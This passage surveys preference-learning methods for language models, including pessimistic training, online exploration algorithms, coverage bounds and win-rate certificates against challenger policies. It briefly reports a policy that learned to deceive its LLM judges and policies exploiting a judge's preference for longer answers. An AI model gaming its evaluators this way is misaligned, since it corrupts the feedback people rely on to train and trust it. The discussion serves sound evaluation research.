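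For the larger experiments, Gupta and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise posts from TL;DR, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model based on PaLM to give helpful answers, using a preference model of the same size. They compared P3O with three methods without pessimism: DPO; REINFORCE, which maximises a learned score; and Nash-EMA, Munos and colleagues' method, which trains against a moving average of the policy under a fixed preference model. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each pair of responses in both orders.

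The table gives P3O's win rates. In every column except the second, each method's checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate against π_ref.

| P3O against | Summaries | Summaries, end of training | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, concise answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 72% | 69% | 60% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 65% | 54% | 60% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 70% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO | 53% | 54% | 59% | 51% |

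Nash-EMA is the most relevant comparison, since both methods use a general preference model and only P3O treats it pessimistically. On summaries, P3O won 66% of comparisons at the best checkpoints and 70% at the end of training, but it lost 67% of comparisons on helpfulness.

Length explains much of the difference. On the helpfulness task, Nash-EMA and REINFORCE produced answers 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half. When the researchers told Gemini to prefer answers that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O's win rate against Nash-EMA rose from 33% to 59%.

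The paper presents the second result as evidence that pessimism prevents the policy from exploiting a preference for longer responses. That is plausible, but the instruction also changed the judge's preferences. A shift of 26 points means that Gemini's preferences on these pairs changed by at least 0.26 on average, far more than any model error considered so far. If P* is Gemini's preference under the first instruction, P3O has a shortfall of at least 0.17, because Nash-EMA beats it two thirds of the time. Under the second instruction, P3O beats every rival in the table, but a policy outside the table might still beat it.

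The summarisation results have the same weakness. The evaluator's instruction for that task described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all produced longer summaries than P3O, whose summaries were about as long as the preferred ones in the data. Some of P3O's advantage may therefore come from matching the instruction, and the researchers report no human judgments that could show how much.

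The experiments do show that pessimism can replace most of the KL penalty. P3O used a penalty strength of only 0.00001 and kept improving or held steady as training continued. DPO and REINFORCE deteriorated badly on summaries at that strength and did best at 1 and 0.1, respectively. It is less clear whether P3O succeeded by staying closer to π_ref, because the main text says REINFORCE stayed closer on summaries, while a figure caption says the pessimistic methods consistently stayed closer.

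## What can fresh comparisons repair or verify?

Fresh comparisons can correct the preference model's errors about answers the policy gives. They can also verify the policy's true win rate against a fixed list of challengers, without using a preference model. Neither gives a guarantee against answers nobody has compared.

### One round of retraining

In one round, the developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, collects a label for each pair, refits P̂ to the old and new labels together, and solves for a new winner.

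The earlier bound on the shortfall was √C₂ · ε₂. More labels on π_ref's responses reduce ε₂ but leave the coverage coefficient C₂ unchanged, while labels on the current policy's responses can reduce C₂. If half of all comparisons are between two responses drawn independently from the current policy, any pair is at most twice as likely under that policy as in the data, however far the policy has moved from π_ref. If the next winner and its rival are each at most three times as likely as the current policy to produce any given response, the density ratio between their pairs and the data is at most 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, and so is C₂.

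Fresh comparisons can correct the model's error about the rare response z. The model wrongly predicts that z always wins, so the KL-penalised winner with τ = 0.1 raises z's share from 0.1% to 12.9%. Pairs of z with a different response then make up 22% of the new comparisons, up from 0.2%, so 100 new labels include about 22 such pairs, and z loses in all of them. The refitted model no longer favours z, and the new winner almost never plays it.

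Without a penalty, the same round achieves nothing. The learned winner always plays z, so every new pair compares z with itself.

### Why the policy's own answers are not enough

The shortfall depends on how the policy fares against other policies, including ones that play responses it never gives. Comparing the policy with itself doesn't measure this, even when the policy randomises. A policy ties with itself under both P̂ and P*, so the average overestimate on these pairs is known to be zero without collecting any labels.

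Suppose π_ref produces a response d once in a million times. Judges prefer d to the ordinary responses 90% of the time, but the model predicts that d loses to them 90% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the penalised winner produces d about 55 times less often than π_ref does. In 100,000 new comparisons between the winner's responses, we expect d to appear 0.004 times, compared with 0.2 times if π_ref had supplied the responses. Yet a policy that always responds with d would beat the winner 90% of the time.

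On-policy sampling corrects overrated responses much better than underrated ones. The policy produces an overrated response more often, and its losses in new comparisons expose the error. But the policy stops producing an underrated response, so there are no new comparisons to correct its rating.

To find d, the developer needs comparisons between the current policy and a second policy that plays d. If the second policy plays d a tenth of the time, 100 labels include about ten comparisons with d, and d wins about nine of them.

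### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

In the online algorithm of Ye and colleagues, each comparison pits the current penalised winner π̂ against a second policy, the "enhancer". The enhancer is the policy π₂ that maximises

max over P of |P(π̂ ≻ π₂) − P̂(π̂ ≻ π₂)| / √(λ + S(P)).

The numerator is how much a candidate model P and P̂ differ on the win rate between the two policies. S(P) is the sum over past rounds of the mean squared difference between P and P̂ on the pairs collected, and λ is a small positive constant. The ratio is large when a model fits the existing data almost as well as P̂ but predicts a very different win rate.

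The enhancer is chosen as the rival whose win rate against π̂ is most uncertain. Once the data determine that win rate closely, they determine the strongest rival's at least as closely, even though nobody knows which policy is the strongest rival. The enhancer therefore needn't be a good policy or the strongest rival.

Such a round must eventually come if new pairs can't keep surprising the learner. A number d, called the eluder coefficient, limits the sum of the squared uncertainties over all rounds, with each term capped at 1. If there are at least 2d rounds, the squared uncertainty is at most one half in at least one of them. Theorem 2 uses T rounds, where T is the smallest number with this property, and

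m = 18·T·log(2T|𝒫|/δ) / ε²

comparisons per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the winner from some round then loses at most ε in penalised payoff against every rival. As before, the class 𝒫 must contain P*.

With a million candidate models, 95% confidence, ε = 0.05 and d = 10, this means 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons, or 59 million in total. The corresponding guarantee for fixed data requires 215,000 comparisons times a coverage coefficient, so the online guarantee needs fewer comparisons once that coefficient exceeds about 275. But if any pair's probability can change without affecting the others, d is at least the number of pairs. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, so they require at least 90 rounds.

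The theorem doesn't identify which round succeeds. The algorithm chooses a round using a validation set, which can compare the policies only with particular opponents.

For language models, Ye and colleagues replace the enhancer with the best of four responses from the current policy, chosen by a tournament. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds, using a separate preference model as P*. Under P*, the online policy beat a policy trained with IPO on fixed data 78% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with its own, the online policy won 17.7% of comparisons and the IPO policy won 9.4%.

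The online method also used more labels per prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. Best-of-four sampling can make a response at most four times as common, so it would hardly help to find d.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, study a method that moves the policy in smaller steps. Let r(y) be the true win rate of response y against the current policy π_t. The target for the next policy is

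π⁺(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/κ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and a larger κ means a smaller step. The method fits a new policy π_{t+1} to this target by regression on N pairs of responses. According to their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average over prompts of TV(π_{t+1}, π⁺)² ≤ constant · C_t · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of responses. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the target for every policy the method might reach, and that the logarithm of the ratio between a candidate policy and the current one has absolute value at most R. The concentrability coefficient C_t compares the average squared error in log-probability differences over pairs drawn from the target and the learned policy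 with the same average over the training pairs.

Sampling from π_t helps keep C_t small. Since π_t beats itself half the time, Z is at least e^(1/(2κ)), so no response is more than e^(1/(2κ)) times as likely under the target as under π_t. With κ = 0.5, this factor is 2.7. Reaching a density ratio of e²⁵, like the one Ye and colleagues cite from a training run, would take at least 25 such steps, with fresh data at each step.

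If π_{t+1} is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of π⁺, its win rate against any fixed opponent is at most 0.05 lower than that of π⁺. But the theorem doesn't bound the shortfall, because π⁺ is only the next target, not a minimax winner. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors from successive rounds to add to the convergence guarantee of Swamy and colleagues, but they don't prove it. Their theorem assumes exact values of r(y), so N isn't the number of individual labels.

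They do prove that the target beats the current policy at least ½ + κ·KL(π⁺‖π_t) of the time. But beating the previous policy isn't enough when preferences are cyclic. In the fifteen-judge example, a developer could replace a with c, c with b, and b with a, winning 60% of comparisons each time and ending up back at a. Rare responses also barely affect total variation. If the target plays d with probability one in a million, a learned policy that drops d is only a millionth farther from the target.

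In their main experiment, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 judged the training responses and also wrote some of them, which supplied examples that the policy might never have produced itself. Judging was the largest expense, at about $34,000 per round of 100,000 prompts, compared with $6,000 for sampling.

### How learning can stall near the reference policy

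*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that repeated sampling from the current policy can fail for a very long time. Its example has one prompt and three responses, where a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, the reference policy chooses a and c with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each and otherwise chooses b.

The learner uses the method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, which trains on pairs sampled from the learner's latest policy. As long as neither a nor c appears, every pair compares b with itself, and the loss is the same for every policy. The reference policy is then a valid minimiser, so the learner may return it and sample from it again. The proof relies on this choice. A solver that broke the tie differently could return another policy, but the data would give no reason to prefer it.

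With 95% probability, learning can stay at π_ref through about 3,350 comparisons at β = 0.02 and 900 million at β = 0.01. Throughout, π_ref loses almost every comparison with a policy that always plays a. If any policy is allowed as a reply, the best reply to π_ref gains about 0.25 in the penalised game.

The paper's remedy, ENPO, adds an exploring policy that looks for opponents on which the existing pairs give little information, and a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Its bound on total loss over T rounds grows with √T and depends on a power of 1/β instead of an exponential. But the constants are so large that, at β = 0.01, the average loss per round in this bound stays above 0.05 for more than 10¹⁵ rounds, even with every logarithm and complexity term set to 1. Round t also uses on the order of t³ labels. Plain sampling from π_ref should find a or c after about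 18 billion comparisons, so ENPO's theoretical advantage appears only at much smaller β.

A second algorithm, BENPO, has a total loss that grows only with log T, like that of the greedy method of Wu and colleagues, but without the exponential factor. BENPO requires an exact solver for the preference game.

The researchers tested a simplified version, DENPO, on Llama 3 8B for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The starting model scored 34.8%.

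| Step size relative to the default | β | Method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

DENPO tolerates large steps much better than the other method, and its best result is 4.6 points higher. But it changes both exploration and stability, so the table can't show which change matters. The training feedback came from a model that gives each answer a single score, so the preferences contained no cycles. The benchmark also uses a fixed opponent, which makes it a poor measure of the worst win rate against all rivals.

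### Faster learning when responses have scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, fresh data can help even without a second policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses DPO when each new batch comes from the latest policy. It assumes that log-probabilities, relative to the starting policy, are linear in known features and that some choice of weights gives the target policy exactly. If the first batch is large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the target and improves its coverage of the target, which makes the next batch more informative.

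Let C be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance R of it, and let ε be the allowed error in the weights. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, and assuming bounded scores, the requirements are:

| Source of comparisons | Comparisons needed | With C = 10,000, R = 9 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy only | C/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Latest policy in each round | the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε) | 45,000 |

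With fresh data, the learner needs fewer comparisons to reach a given precision, but the first batch must still be at least of order C. If the starting policy rarely produces anything informative, the learner has to collect many comparisons before it can improve.

The paper also proposes replacing half of each batch with pairs drawn from a fixed exploratory distribution, chosen before training to minimise the largest uncertainty in the model's predictions. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. To compute this distribution, the developer must know the features of every possible response.

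These results don't carry over to general preferences, where comparisons among common responses may reveal nothing about an untried one.

### Checking the winner against named challengers

The second, simpler use of fresh labels is to test the winner directly. The developer freezes the policy and chooses challengers, such as π_ref, the previous version, a competitor's model and a policy trained specifically to beat the winner. For each comparison, the developer draws a prompt at random, samples one response from the winner and one from the challenger, and shows them in random order to a randomly drawn judge, who picks one.

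By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of n independent labels that the winner gets exceeds its true win rate by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). This is half the earlier two-sided bound, because only overestimates matter here. For M challengers, the failure probabilities add up to at most 5% if

n ≥ ln(M/0.05) / (2t²).

With 20 challengers and a tolerance of 0.03, the developer needs ln(400)/0.0018, or about 3,330, labels per challenger, for a total of about 66,600. If the lowest observed win rate is 51%, the developer can be 95% confident that the policy's true win rate against every challenger is at least 48%.

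| Challengers | Tolerance | Labels per challenger | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1,665 | 1,665 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1,199 | about 24,000 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 3,329 | about 66,600 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 29,958 | about 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 5,502 | about 5.5 million |

The same 3,330 prompts can be used for every challenger, because adding up failure probabilities doesn't require the 20 results to be independent. Labelling one prompt many times can't replace drawing new prompts, since the winner may do unusually well on that prompt.

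Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. Near a 50% win rate, a normal approximation gives about 2,190 labels per challenger. A perfect minimax winner that ties with all 20 challengers will still usually receive a certificate below 50%. With 3,330 labels per challenger, its lowest observed win rate will typically be about 48.4%, so the certificate guarantees only 45.4%.

The labels used to certify a policy must play no part in training or choosing it, because of the selection effect described earlier. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate policies from successive rounds and wants to use the same labels to pick one and certify it. The bound must then cover 400 pairings, and each needs about 4,990 labels, or about 2 million in total. It usually takes fewer labels to pick a policy with one set and certify only that policy with another.

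### Which other rivals the certificate covers

A policy that wins at least 48% of the time against each of 20 challengers also wins at least 48% of the time against any mixture of them, because its win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of its win rates against the individual challengers. This bound needs no further labels, and it holds even if a rival chooses the weights after seeing the results.

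However, the mixture's weights must be the same for every prompt. Suppose medical and legal prompts are equally common, and the winner loses every comparison with challenger A on medical prompts but wins every one on legal prompts, while the reverse holds for challenger B. The winner then has a 50% win rate against each challenger and against any mixture of the two. But a rival that uses A for medical prompts and B for legal ones beats it every time. That rival isn't a mixture with fixed weights, and neither is one that samples an answer from each challenger and returns the better one.

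The certificate alone does not give the same level of guarantee for policies outside the set of mixtures. In the fifteen-judge cycle, a policy that always plays a can pass a test against b with a 60% win rate and still lose to c 60% of the time. Training a challenger to exploit the winner makes the test harder, but failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists. However, if a challenger's true win rate is 60%, the shortfall is at least 0.10.

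### Whose labels count

The labels must come from the population that defines P*. A change of judges lowers a certificate just as it lowers the uniform bound. If annotators and users differ in a tenth of their members, a win rate certified at 48% among annotators could be as low as 38% among users. Collecting more labels from annotators wouldn't reduce that difference.

Labels from a language-model judge are cheaper than labels from people, but the judge's preferences, like the learned model's, may differ from people's. The policy of Liu and colleagues had learned to deceive its judges, so thousands of fresh labels from GPT-4.1 would only have confirmed that GPT-4.1 prefers its answers. Finding out whether people also prefer them would require labels from people.

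The prompts must also match the intended use. A certificate based on general prompts can miss complete failure on the 1% of prompts about drug doses, just as the average-error bound did.

### Certificates and training-error bounds

A certificate works for a policy trained by any method, however far the policy has moved from the data. It doesn't depend on ε₂, a coverage coefficient or the assumption that a model class contains P*. When the learned winner and its rivals moved as far from π_ref as best-of-16 sampling does, the coverage bound with ε₂ = 0.05 guaranteed only a 9% win rate. If the winner wins half of 3,330 fresh comparisons against one such rival, the certificate guarantees a win rate of at least 47% against it.

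| | Coverage bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | ε₂ and a coverage coefficient | About 3,330 fresh labels for each of 20 challengers |
| Rivals covered | All rivals with a small enough coefficient | Named challengers and their mixtures |
| Effect of moving far from the data | Can make the bound useless | None |
| After retraining | Needs a new coefficient and error estimate | Needs new labels |

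Unlike a finite list of challengers, the coverage bound can apply to rivals that nobody has built yet. But its coefficient is unknown for large neural networks, so a developer can rarely tell which rivals it covers.
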